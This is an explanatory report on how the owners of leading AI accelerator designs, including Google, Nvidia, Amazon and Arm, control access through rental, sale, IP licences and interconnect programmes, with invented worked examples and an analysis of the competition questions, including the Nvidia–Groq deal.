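# Licensing advanced AI hardware to a few partners: effects on access, oversight and concentration

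## What does it mean to control AI hardware by licence?

Advanced AI systems run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of training or running AI models. A small number of firms hold the rights to the leading designs. Such a firm, called the hardware owner here, can keep its chip for its own use, rent out time on it, sell it, or license the design so that others can make it. Under each arrangement, it can choose who gets access. In public debate, people often call the whole practice "licensing", although much of it does not involve licensing a design. The owner's choice affects which researchers can study or reproduce a powerful AI system, what public authorities can find out about its use, and how many firms can compete to build one.

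### The layers of AI hardware

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) can run almost any program. An accelerator handles a narrower range of work much faster. It carries out huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and these make up most of the work of running an AI model. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first built for video games. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another. Accelerators still need CPUs. Arm, the British firm whose processor designs are used in nearly all smartphones, said in its filing for the year to March 2025 that the CPU is vital to every AI system, whether it handles the work alone or shares it with an accelerator. Compute is the processing capacity available for training or running models.

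An accelerator combines several kinds of intellectual property. One is the instruction set, the list of commands a chip can carry out. Many different chips can use the same instruction set, and software written for one will then generally run on the others. Another is the chip design, the detailed plan of the circuits that carry out the commands. Creating a design from scratch usually takes several years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Dina (2026), in *Raja Koduri’s Oxmiq raises $35m to rent out AI chip design*.

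A single accelerator is too small for the largest models, so builders join many of them through an interconnect, the links that let them work as one machine. Nvidia's interconnect, NVLink, moves 900 gigabytes a second in and out of each Hopper-generation GPU, according to The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers*. Accelerators also need a software stack. Programmers usually write in a framework, a toolkit such as PyTorch, and a compiler translates their code into commands for the particular chip. Most chip designers own no factory and send their finished plans to a foundry, a contract chip manufacturer.

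These layers usually belong to different firms. Google's eighth-generation TPUs are paired with a host CPU that uses Arm's architecture, and they run several frameworks that developers elsewhere already know, according to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*. The US chip firm Broadcom reportedly helped to design one of the two versions and Taiwan's MediaTek led the design of the other, while the Taiwanese foundry TSMC apparently makes at least the computing parts, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. A firm that controls only one layer may therefore have power over the whole machine, since someone with a perfect copy of a chip but no compiler for it can do very little.

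### Five routes from owner to user

Outsiders can get access to the hardware in a few ways, which differ in who ends up with the chip, who learns how it works, and who can end the arrangement.

| Route | Who holds the chip | Who sees the design | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house use only | The owner | The owner | No outsider has access to lose |
| Cloud rental | The owner or a cloud firm | The owner; customers see only how their programs run | The owner or cloud firm, by closing an account |
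| Direct sale | The buyer | The owner; the buyer has the chip without the plans | Nobody, for chips already delivered; the owner can refuse new chips, repairs and updates |
| IP licence | The licensee, then its customers | The licensee, as far as the contract allows | The owner, on the grounds that the contract lists |
| Joint design | Whoever the contract names | Each partner, at least for its own part | Either partner, as far as the contract allows |

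An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a firm called Aldine designs an accelerator, the Plover.

While Aldine keeps the Plover in-house, only Aldine's staff can run programs on it. Millions of people may use a chatbot that runs on Plovers, but none of them can give the chip a command or measure how it behaves. For years, Google did much the same with its TPUs, which Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow* describes as "once reserved for internal use".

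The number of users can grow very quickly once Aldine opens a cloud service, because a university group, for example, can rent forty Plovers for a weekend without buying any hardware. The chips stay in Aldine's buildings, where Aldine can see how much each account uses, set quotas, and cut off a customer the same day. Rental services differ in how directly customers can use the hardware. Many cloud customers work inside a virtual machine, a layer of software that divides up the hardware and hides part of it. Bare-metal rental, which Google offers on its newest TPUs, removes that layer and lets customers address the hardware directly, but they still don't get the plans. Aldine can also choose its customers. If it promised its whole stock to two large AI laboratories, the university group could not rent Plovers at any price.

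Now Aldine sells Plovers to six companies, which install them in their own data centres. Each buyer decides who may use its machines and can rent them out unless the sale contract forbids it. Aldine cannot switch the machines off, but the buyers still depend on it for everything that comes after the sale. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described a TPU system to investors as hardware, system software and compilers assembled together. A customer who buys such a bundle owns the machine outright but will probably still want the seller's next compiler.

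Under an IP licence, a private contract to use a protected design on stated terms, Aldine gives access to fewer outsiders but shows them far more. It gives the Plover's design files to one firm, Bexley, whose engineers can read them and, if the contract permits, change them. Nobody else benefits for some time, because Bexley has to fit the design into a complete chip and pay a foundry to make it. Arm estimates that developing a chip can take two to three years after the processor design is ready. Bexley's customers can then use the chip too, and Aldine may never learn who they are.

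Licences of this strict kind exist in AI hardware. Nellis reports in *Synopsys, Amazon Web Services sign chip design licensing deal* that Amazon's cloud division agreed in September 2026 to pay more than $1 billion over several years for chip blueprints from Synopsys, a US maker of chip-design software. Amazon designs its own accelerators, called Trainium, but the companies did not disclose which Amazon chips will use the blueprints. Oxmiq, the start-up that Dina describes, similarly offers a complete GPU design for licensing and leaves its licensees to make and sell the chips.

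Aldine could also bring in a partner before the Plover exists. The effect on the number of users depends on who the partner is. A firm in Broadcom's position learns a good deal about an accelerator but need not train models on it, so more people know the design while no new user gets access. If the partner is an AI laboratory that wants a chip designed for its own models, the result may be an accelerator that only one outside firm can use.

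Most restricted access to accelerators today comes from selective sale and rental, not from licences in the strict sense. Google is the clearest case. Kurian named three ways in which it earns money from TPUs: rental in its own cloud, direct sale, and a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. None of the three gives a customer the right to make a TPU. Google restricts access by choosing which customers to sell to. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, said in April 2026 that the firm would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers" in their own data centres, as quoted in Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026). The Information judged the market for TPUs outside Google's cloud to be relatively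 concentrated. Nvidia mainly sells finished chips and systems, and its licence for outside chip designers, NVLink Fusion, covers the interconnect but not the GPU design.

### What the terms of an IP licence decide

Arm's *What is Software Licensing?* defines an IP licence as a contract that lets others use protected designs or inventions, usually for a fee and other considerations. The fee often combines a payment for access to the design with a royalty on each chip shipped. The other considerations have more influence than the fee on who gets the technology.

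A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to license the licensee's rivals too. Arm has built its business on such contracts, licensing each processor design to several companies and charging each a fraction of what the work would have cost in-house. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) lists 56 licences of its fullest subscription and 329 of a cheaper one at the end of March 2026. Under an exclusive licence, the owner promises not to license anyone else, though perhaps only in one country or for a few years. If Bexley has an exclusive licence for the Plover, a rival that wants the design has to go to Bexley, which can pass on the permission only if its own contract includes the right to sublicense.

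Arm's agreement with Arm China, a company that Arm does not control, shows how a contract can divide these rights in detail. As Arm describes it, Arm China is the exclusive distributor of Arm's licences to Chinese customers and sets its own prices. It may sublicense standard designs on Arm's model terms, but it needs Arm's consent for anything non-standard and may not develop its own processor cores. The first term runs to April 2048. Either side can end the agreement early only on certain grounds, such as bankruptcy or a serious breach that the other side fails to fix, so an owner with a contract like this cannot withdraw access at will.

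A field-of-use clause restricts what a licensee may use the technology for. As The Next Platform described NVLink Fusion at its launch, a licensee could use it to connect its own CPU to Nvidia's GPUs, or its own accelerator to Nvidia's CPU, but not to build a machine in which both were its own. Universities face a milder version of this kind of clause. According to SemiAccurate's *A long look at how ARM licenses chips* (2013), Arm's free academic licence once covered designs that the company itself said would not work if manufactured. Today Arm lets academic members manufacture up to 1,000 chips for non-commercial research each time they send a design to the foundry, so a research group can test a physical processor rather than only simulate one.

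Contracts also differ in how much design work they leave to the licensee. At one end, the owner supplies a finished core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions, sometimes already tuned for a particular foundry. AnandTech's *ARM Details Built on ARM Cortex Technology License* describes an intermediate licence, which lets the licensee adjust some features of a finished core but not rework its basic structure. At the other end, an architecture licence grants the instruction set and leaves the licensee to design its own core, as Apple and Qualcomm have done. This gives the most independence but suits the fewest firms, because the licensee needs a large design team as well as money for the fee. AnandTech's *The ARM Diaries, Part 1* counted only 15 companies with an architecture licence from Arm in the early 2010s. It also reports that Arm chose up to three partners for each new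 processor and gave them the design before any other licensee. Two firms with the same contractual rights could therefore receive a design months apart.

Some clauses limit what people may find out or publish about hardware they already have. A ban on reverse engineering stops the signatory from taking a chip or its software apart to work out how it functions. Other clauses ban the signatory from publishing test results, such as speed or error rates, or require the owner's consent first. Both kinds of clause can appear in software terms and cloud contracts as well as in design licences, so they can bind people who will never see the chip's design. For example, the university group renting forty Plovers might discover that the chip gives slightly different answers on repeated runs, but have no right to say so in a paper.

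### Three permissions with one name

The word "licence" has two more meanings in arguments about AI chips. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. An operating licence, which is so far only a proposal, would be a cryptographic code that a chip would have to verify before it could perform certain work.

One order for Plovers could involve all three kinds of licence. Bexley makes the chips under its IP licence from Aldine, and a customer abroad wants ten thousand of them. Aldine's contract cannot authorise the shipment, because Bexley's government controls the export of such chips, so Bexley has to apply to the authorities for an export licence. That licence would not oblige anyone to sell the chips, and it would not give the customer a right to see or copy the design. If the Plover also had a built-in check of the proposed kind,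 the customer might still need a fresh code after delivery before starting a very large training run. Depending on the scheme, that code could come from Aldine, a public body, or both together.

Each kind of licence has a different issuer and is enforced differently. Aldine can sue a licensee that breaks its contract. A state can fine or prosecute a firm that exports without permission. An operating licence would not need a court in the first instance, because the chip would not do unlicensed work. Headlines about a chip company winning a licence for sales to China almost always refer to export licences, and they do not establish whether the company will sell to any particular Chinese buyer, or on what terms.

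## Who owns the leading designs, and whom do they admit?

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's own designs provide most of the rest. Nvidia sells finished GPUs to a wide range of customers and licenses parts of its interconnect. Amazon built its Trainium accelerators to rent out through its cloud. Google, whose policy has changed the most, used its TPU only internally for years, then rented it out, and in 2026 began selling it to customers it chooses.

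### The TPU's route out of Google

Google first designed TPUs more than a decade ago for its own needs, such as voice recognition and translation, according to Vahdat's *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026). It began renting them to cloud customers in 2018. Google has also decided to deliver TPUs to selected customers' data centres. In April 2026, on the *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Pichai linked this decision to growing demand from AI laboratories, financial firms and users of high-performance computing.

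The first systems arrived between April and June, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, did not name the buyers or describe the terms. TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* (2026) reports that she expected most of the revenue in 2027.

Haranas reports that by the third quarter, sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to growth at Google Cloud, whose quarterly revenue had doubled to $30.7 billion. Kurian added that the cloud platform still brought in the vast majority of that revenue. Alphabet does not publish separate TPU revenue or profit margins, according to Reuters, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the business now comes from hardware sales.

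Google's executives have given slightly different counts of TPU customers. In late October 2026, Kurian claimed more than 100 "significant" ones. On 9 November, Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, put the total at nearly 100 and mentioned universities and retailers as well as AI laboratories and trading firms. Neither said how many of these customers had TPUs in their own buildings. Kurian said the customers he counted start on Google's cloud platform, so most of them are probably renting.

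### The largest customers

The best-documented outside customer is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it had to disclose its contracts before selling shares to the public. In October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million TPUs in Google's cloud, and in April 2026 it agreed a deal with Google and Broadcom for several more gigawatts of capacity from 2027, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir's *OpenAI rakibinin Kapısını Çaldı* (2026). Data-centre firms often measure capacity by the electricity it draws, and a million TPUs need a little over one gigawatt, by the figures in Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*.

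Anthropic's amended share prospectus commits it to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for cloud capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as the suppliers deliver it. The Google figure is not a price for TPUs alone, since Google's cloud also rents out Nvidia GPUs.

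Press reports have given much larger totals, first up to $567 billion in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and later $895.4 billion through 2045 in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Such totals can mix fixed obligations with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns about one estimate of $807 billion. The minimum a customer owes a named supplier is a safer measure of how much of that supplier's capacity the customer has reserved.

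Anthropic is also leasing hardware. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October 2026, three banks and Blackstone will finance a new company that buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, UA.News reports. UA.News does not link this company to Google's own joint venture with Blackstone. Broadcom has promised to limit the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying, by covering any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion, the difference between the guaranteed $29 billion and the sale price.

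Lenders have reason to want that guarantee. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder than Nvidia's GPUs to lease to a second customer, because fewer firms are set up to use them. A restricted chip is therefore worth less as collateral, and a buyer without a guarantor like Broadcom might have to pay more to borrow.

OpenAI may be the next to buy Google's TPUs, but the companies have not announced a contract. In June 2025, OpenAI said that it was testing rented TPUs and had no plans to use them at scale, according to Tamindir. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that it intended to buy them. Bloomberg then confirmed the plan through its own source, but the final terms were unknown and both companies declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI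 plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). It is also unclear whether the chips would go into OpenAI's own data centres.

There is less evidence about Meta. Peddie described it as being in advanced talks over TPUs, and it rents cloud capacity from Google, but neither fact shows that Meta has TPUs in its own buildings.

Some of Google's new partners plan to offer TPUs to their own customers. Oracle announced on 27 October 2026 that it would offer TPUs in its cloud, with the first capacity due in 2027. Google has a similar agreement with the infrastructure firm Crux AI, and a joint venture with Blackstone that is also meant to provide TPUs as a cloud service. If these plans go ahead, a customer that has never dealt with Google could rent a TPU from Oracle, though Google would still decide how many TPUs Oracle gets.

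### How many TPUs, and who gets them first?

Google does not publish its production figures, and outside forecasts differ widely. Peddie expects a steady rise. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) gives far higher numbers and attributes them to Google. The research firm Fubon's forecast covers only the ninth generation, and TechSpot reports it under the label "rumor mill".

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
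|---|---|---|---|
| Peddie | about 4 million | 5 million | 7 million |
| The Next Web | 4.3 million | 10 million | more than 35 million |
| Fubon, in TechSpot | none given | none given | 12–15 million, ninth generation only |

The forecasts nearly agree for 2026 but differ fivefold for 2028, so the later numbers are not very reliable. For comparison, Fubon expects Nvidia to ship 12.4 million data-centre GPUs in 2028.

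A larger supply of chips would not necessarily lead to more customers. Ghoshal reports that Google still keeps most of its TPUs, either for its own work or to rent out through its own cloud. Pichai said in July 2026 that the first priority was the compute Google needs to compete in developing frontier models, and that outside sales would have to fit around this.

Much of any extra output may also go to a single buyer. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) estimate in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that by 2029 Anthropic will use more TPUs than Google DeepMind, Google's own AI laboratory. This is an analysts' projection, but it is consistent with the size of Anthropic's contracts.

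### Trainium

Amazon announced Trainium in 2020 as a chip for its cloud customers, whereas Google at first used TPUs only in-house. Anthropic is a major user of Trainium too. It spreads its work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD but does not disclose the proportions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Google and Amazon own the two most widely used alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and both have committed a great deal of capacity to Anthropic.

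However, Amazon is not independent of Nvidia. In December 2025 it announced that it was designing its future Trainium4 chip to work with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's licensing programme for its interconnect.

### What Nvidia licenses through NVLink Fusion

In Nvidia's large systems, each GPU has NVLink ports that connect it to separate switch chips, which pass data between any two GPUs in the group. Adding a different chip to such a system requires a compatible port on that chip and a switch to plug it into. When Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025, it opened the port to outsiders but remained the only seller of the switch.

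A partner can join in two ways. In the first, a firm that has designed its own CPU licenses a block of circuitry called NVLink-C2C and builds it into the CPU, which can then connect directly to an Nvidia GPU. The firm manufactures the CPU itself, but every machine that uses the connection also contains GPUs bought from Nvidia.

A firm with its own accelerator gets less of the design. Nvidia supplies a chiplet, a small finished piece of silicon that sits in the same package as the partner's chip. The accelerator sends data to the chiplet over UCIe, an open standard, and the chiplet translates it into NVLink's format, so the partner doesn't have to build its own NVLink port. The partner needs Nvidia's switches to connect its accelerators into a large group, and under the launch terms described earlier it also had to use Nvidia's CPU.

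Nvidia may have relaxed that last condition. Amazon said that Trainium4 would share racks with Graviton, its own CPU, which suggests that an important enough partner can supply both the CPU and the accelerator. Amazon would still depend on Nvidia to connect its accelerators. A partner in this position has replaced the GPU, Nvidia's most profitable product, but must buy other Nvidia parts to expand its system.

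Nvidia's first named partners were MediaTek, Marvell, Alchip, Astera Labs, Synopsys and Cadence, along with Fujitsu and Qualcomm for CPUs. Intel agreed in September 2025 to make CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, and Arm joined the programme two months later. The list is longer than "a few partners" implies, but most of these firms design chips, or sell the tools and components for designing them, and do not train large models. The programme gives them a way to serve a customer like Amazon, but does not by itself provide any new laboratory with an accelerator.

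### UALink, the open alternative

Nvidia's competitors have tried to make the interconnect a shared standard. In May 2024, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced a group to develop UALink, a published specification for linking up to 1,024 accelerators. Any member can build a UALink port or switch, so in principle a buyer could combine one firm's accelerators with another's switches, and no single firm could withhold the whole system.

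The first UALink specification was planned for the third quarter of 2024 but appeared in April 2025. Manufacturers could then begin completing the switch chips, which take a year or more to develop. Instead of waiting for them, AMD chose to carry UALink's traffic over Ethernet in Helios, the large system it planned for 2026. Ethernet is the ordinary networking standard, for which fast switches already existed.

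Nvidia had been shipping NVLink since 2016. In 2025, a firm choosing an interconnect could use that working product on Nvidia's terms, or it could implement the open UALink specification, for which no finished products were yet on sale. This helps explain why Amazon chose NVLink for Trainium4. Amazon had also joined the UALink group, so membership of an open standard does not stop a firm from taking a proprietary licence.

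### Who owns the world's AI compute?

The most detailed public estimates come from the research institute Epoch AI, which measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, at a type of low-precision arithmetic common in AI. Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, which can matter as much as speed for some work.

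Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. It gives no uncertainty range for either share because it has no probabilistic model for these figures, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Google was the largest single owner, with around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its holdings were TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The other large cloud companies relied mainly on Nvidia.

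Epoch AI builds these estimates from company accounts, analysts' work and press reports. They exclude chips smuggled into China and the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. They also count every TPU as Google's, a rule Epoch AI says it will revisit as outside sales begin (*Methodology*, 2026). The rule had little effect on the 2025 estimates, because Google delivered its first TPUs to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026, but it would overstate Google's share in later data.

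OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's heaviest users of AI chips, but they own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
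| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the top two is uncertain. The five developers' medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, so the five were using about 30% of them. The rest ran search engines, advertising systems and the programs of many smaller customers.

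These figures also qualify the claim that Google keeps its chips for itself. Google's quarter of the 20 million is 5 million, and the median estimate for DeepMind is about a third of that. Epoch AI earlier guessed that DeepMind's share was slightly under half. Either way, more than half of Google's compute probably went to its other products and to cloud customers, although Epoch AI cannot tell how much went to each.

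### How small is the circle of partners?

Owners of the leading designs admit very few companies to them. Broadcom and MediaTek help Google develop TPUs, and The Next Web reports talks with Marvell about a further version, but there is no public sign that any of these firms is allowed to produce a TPU of its own. Nvidia has admitted more companies through NVLink Fusion, but only to its interconnect. But more firms now have designs of their own. IEEE ComSoc describes a partnership through 2029 under which Meta is developing a series of accelerators with Broadcom. Microsoft has its Maia chips, and OpenAI plans to start using a chip called Jalapeno, also developed with Broadcom, by the end of 2026. A very rich company that cannot license a leading design can therefore commission another one, and several have gone to Broadcom to do so.

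Who can buy AI chips depends on the seller. Nvidia's customers include large cloud companies, smaller specialist clouds such as CoreWeave, and AI developers such as SpaceXAI. Google has few known or prospective recipients for TPUs outside its own data centres, and it has not identified the first ones. As of late 2026, "a small number of partners" accurately describes access to TPU hardware, but not to accelerators in general.

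The number of customers is a misleading measure of access to rented capacity. About a hundred organisations use TPUs, including universities, and Oracle's service should add more. But Anthropic's minimum commitment of $121.3 billion equals nearly a quarter of the $514 billion in signed but undelivered business that Google Cloud reported in July 2026, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. The ratio is only approximate, because the two figures come from different dates and may not cover the same contracts. Small renters have to compete for the remaining capacity, and Pichai described Google as still short of supply. Anthropic can go elsewhere when one supplier runs out. Between May and October 2026 it signed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia-based capacity owned by SpaceX, a direct competitor, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion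 on computing capacity* (2026). A university that needs a few hundred accelerators for a month has no such bargaining power.

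## Why license to only a few, and when does that harm competition?

An owner that licenses its hardware to another firm earns a fee but may also strengthen a rival. *Licensing the market for technology* (Arora and Fosfuri, 2003) analyses this trade-off. It calls the fee income the revenue effect, and the profit that the owner loses in its own product market the rent dissipation effect. The owner gains from each further licence as long as the fee exceeds the lost profit. The same reasoning applies to selective sale and rental, with the price of the chips in place of the licence fee.

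### A worked example

Suppose Aldine, the invented owner of the Plover accelerator, also runs an AI service. Three other firms with AI services want to license the Plover. The figures are also invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Firm admitted | Fee to Aldine | Loss to Aldine's own AI service | Net effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bexley | 30 | 15 | +15 | 15 |
| Corran | 25 | 20 | +5 | 20 |
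| Dunmore | 15 | 25 | −10 | 10 |

The fees fall because each new licensee has to compete with the firms that already use the chip. The losses rise because Dunmore's service is the most similar to Aldine's and would take the most customers from it. Aldine therefore stops at two licences. Its customers might have preferred three, since another competitor would probably have lowered prices, but Aldine wouldn't gain from their savings.

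Now suppose another company sells an accelerator nearly as good as the Plover. If Aldine refuses Dunmore a licence, Dunmore buys the other chip and takes most of the same customers. Aldine loses perhaps 22 by refusing and 25 by licensing, before any fee, so the licence costs it only 3. Dunmore will pay less than before because it has an alternative, but even a fee of 10 leaves Aldine 7 better off than refusing would, so it licenses all three firms. Arora and Fosfuri reach the same result in their model, where competition between owners of rival technologies can lead them to license when a sole owner would not.

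This may explain why Google supplies TPUs to Anthropic, a rival AI developer that also uses Nvidia's and Amazon's chips. Refusing would have cost Google revenue without removing the rival. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so it shares in Anthropic's gains. A refusal would do more damage to a developer that could not find enough chips elsewhere, so each owner's choice of partners matters more when accelerators are generally scarce.

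An owner's other businesses also affect how widely it licenses. A firm that only licenses designs has no AI service or chip sales to lose, so it has good reason to license widely. Arm was in that position for most of its history.

### Ordinary reasons for a small circle

An owner may have few partners because it has too few chips, not because it wants to weaken anyone. If Aldine can make 100,000 Plovers and needs 60,000 itself, two large orders could take the remaining 40,000, and it would have to turn other buyers away whatever its licensing policy. Google has said it is short of supply in this way.

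Support is expensive too. Somebody has to install the machines, replace failed parts and help the buyer's programmers adapt their code. If that costs Aldine $5 million a year per site, an order that brings in $3 million is not worth taking. Large customers will then get the hardware first, whether or not they compete with Aldine.

An owner has a security reason to limit IP licences in particular. Once a licensee's engineers have the design files, Aldine cannot be sure of getting every copy back, and each new licensee adds people who could leak them. Cloud customers never receive the files, so this reason does not justify refusing to rent them access to the hardware.

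Outsiders can partly test these explanations. If scarcity is the cause, the owner should license to more partners as production grows. If support costs are the cause, the owner should accept any large enough order. Neither explains why an owner would refuse a large competitor that can pay while selling to a similar customer that doesn't compete with it.

### When would an owner shut out a rival?

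Foreclosure means denying rivals an input they need, or worsening the terms on which they get it. The owner of a design can do this without refusing a licence, by delivering the newest design late, withholding the tools for testing it, or setting a fee that leaves the rival no profit.

Economists associated with the University of Chicago argue that the owner of the only usable chip can often take its profit through the fee alone, without shutting out rivals (foreclosure). Suppose one large customer would bring Aldine's own AI service a profit of $6 million. Dunmore has a better model and could earn $10 million from the same customer before paying for chips. If Aldine charges Dunmore $8 million, it earns $2 million more than it would by serving the customer itself. Dunmore keeps $2 million, and the customer gets the better model.

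The table, in which Aldine refuses Dunmore, seems to contradict this because it assumes a fixed annual fee. A fixed fee leaves Dunmore free to cut its prices, and no fee can make up for the profit lost in a price war. A royalty on each unit of use raises Dunmore's cost per sale, which discourages it from cutting prices. Aldine can then admit Dunmore and protect its own profits, although customers pay more than they would in open competition.

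The Chicago reply is therefore most convincing when the owner can set the royalty freely and measure use, and does not expect the licensee to threaten the chip business itself. If an old contract limited the royalty in the example to $3 million, Aldine would earn more by keeping the customer for itself. It could not lawfully cancel the contract, but it might be tempted to give the licensee worse support.

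The reply is also weaker if Dunmore could later become a chipmaker, using its profits and what it has learned from the Plover to design an accelerator that other firms would buy. Aldine could then lose income from all its chip customers, which could be worth far more than Dunmore's fee. Several large AI companies are already developing their own accelerators, so owners have reason to consider this risk.

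Even a deliberate refusal to license a chip to a rival does little harm to competition if the rival can buy a comparable chip elsewhere. The harm is greatest when the rival has no good substitute and customers face higher prices or worse products because the rival is weaker.

### Nvidia and Groq

In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license chip technology from Groq, a start-up that former Google engineers founded in 2016. Here the dominant firm was the licensee. Groq designed an accelerator called the language processing unit (LPU) for inference, the running of a finished model to answer users' requests. Nvidia's GPUs are used for both training and inference. Groq claimed that its chips used as little as a tenth of the energy GPUs need to run large language models.

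Groq's licence to Nvidia is non-exclusive. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia with other staff. Groq said it would continue as an independent company with a new chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). The new chief executive is Simon Edwards, previously Groq's finance chief. Groq also kept its cloud business.

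Published figures for the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq range from $17 billion to about $20 billion. The higher figure comes from News Quantified's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion*, a repost of CNBC's story. The lower comes from Nvidia's accounts, which show $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Both figures are more than double the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued all of Groq three months earlier.

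The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia assigned $14.4 billion of the price to goodwill and $2.5 billion to technology. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that a buyer cannot assign to identifiable assets, and US accounting rules let a buyer record it only when it has acquired a business. Nvidia therefore appears to have accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business. Competition law applies a different test, so the accounting does not settle the legal question.

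Nvidia may have paid a high price because it has far more customers than Groq had and could earn more from the same design. As the dominant firm, it may also have paid to protect its existing profits. If an independent Groq had forced Nvidia to cut its prices, Nvidia could have lost more than Groq gained, which would have made it willing to pay more than Groq was worth alone. A truly non-exclusive licence would not give Nvidia that protection, because Groq could still compete or license the LPU to another chipmaker. But the deal could still protect Nvidia if Groq cannot develop the LPU without the people who left.

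Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued that it probably cannot in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 19 March 2026 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They said the departures made a Groq licence much less valuable to anyone else, because the technology would no longer keep pace with competitors. They called the deal an acquisition "in all but name". Nvidia had announced an inference processor based on Groq's technology three days before the letter.

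The senators also cited OpenAI as a customer Groq lost. OpenAI had reportedly considered Groq's chips for some inference work, but the talks ended after Nvidia's deal, and OpenAI later agreed to buy three gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia. This suggests harm, since a large buyer lost an alternative supplier, but it does not show that OpenAI would have signed with Groq or that Groq could have delivered enough chips. The senators asked who would own the LPU's intellectual property and whether third parties could still license it. Public answers would be more informative about competition than the label "non-exclusive" is.

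The Justice Department opened an inquiry soon after the deal and later sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to people quoted in a September 2026 Indian Express report. They said the department might find no wrongdoing or might fine Nvidia, but would probably not require it to undo the deal.

Nvidia's spokesperson called the deal an example of "the American system working as designed" and said the law protects the right of inventors and workers to pursue their dreams. Nvidia also maintains that Groq runs and funds its cloud operation independently, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4% As DOJ Probes Whether $20B Groq Deal Dodges*. Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August 2026 it announced that it was raising $350 million in a round that Nvidia planned to join.

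Groq's survival as a cloud company helps Nvidia's case, because some firms in similar deals have become little more than shells. But Groq could rent out its existing chips for years without designing a competitive successor. A new LPU generation from Groq's own engineers, or a licence to another chipmaker, would be better evidence that it still competes. Nvidia's planned investment would also give Nvidia a financial interest in a company that is supposed to be its rival.

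### Arm begins to compete with its licensees

Arm's position changed in March 2026, when it launched its own data-centre processor, the Arm AGI CPU. The new business could bring in $15 billion a year within five years, according to The Straits Times' *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (2026). By October, Arm (2026) was promoting complete equipment racks built around the processor with partner companies.

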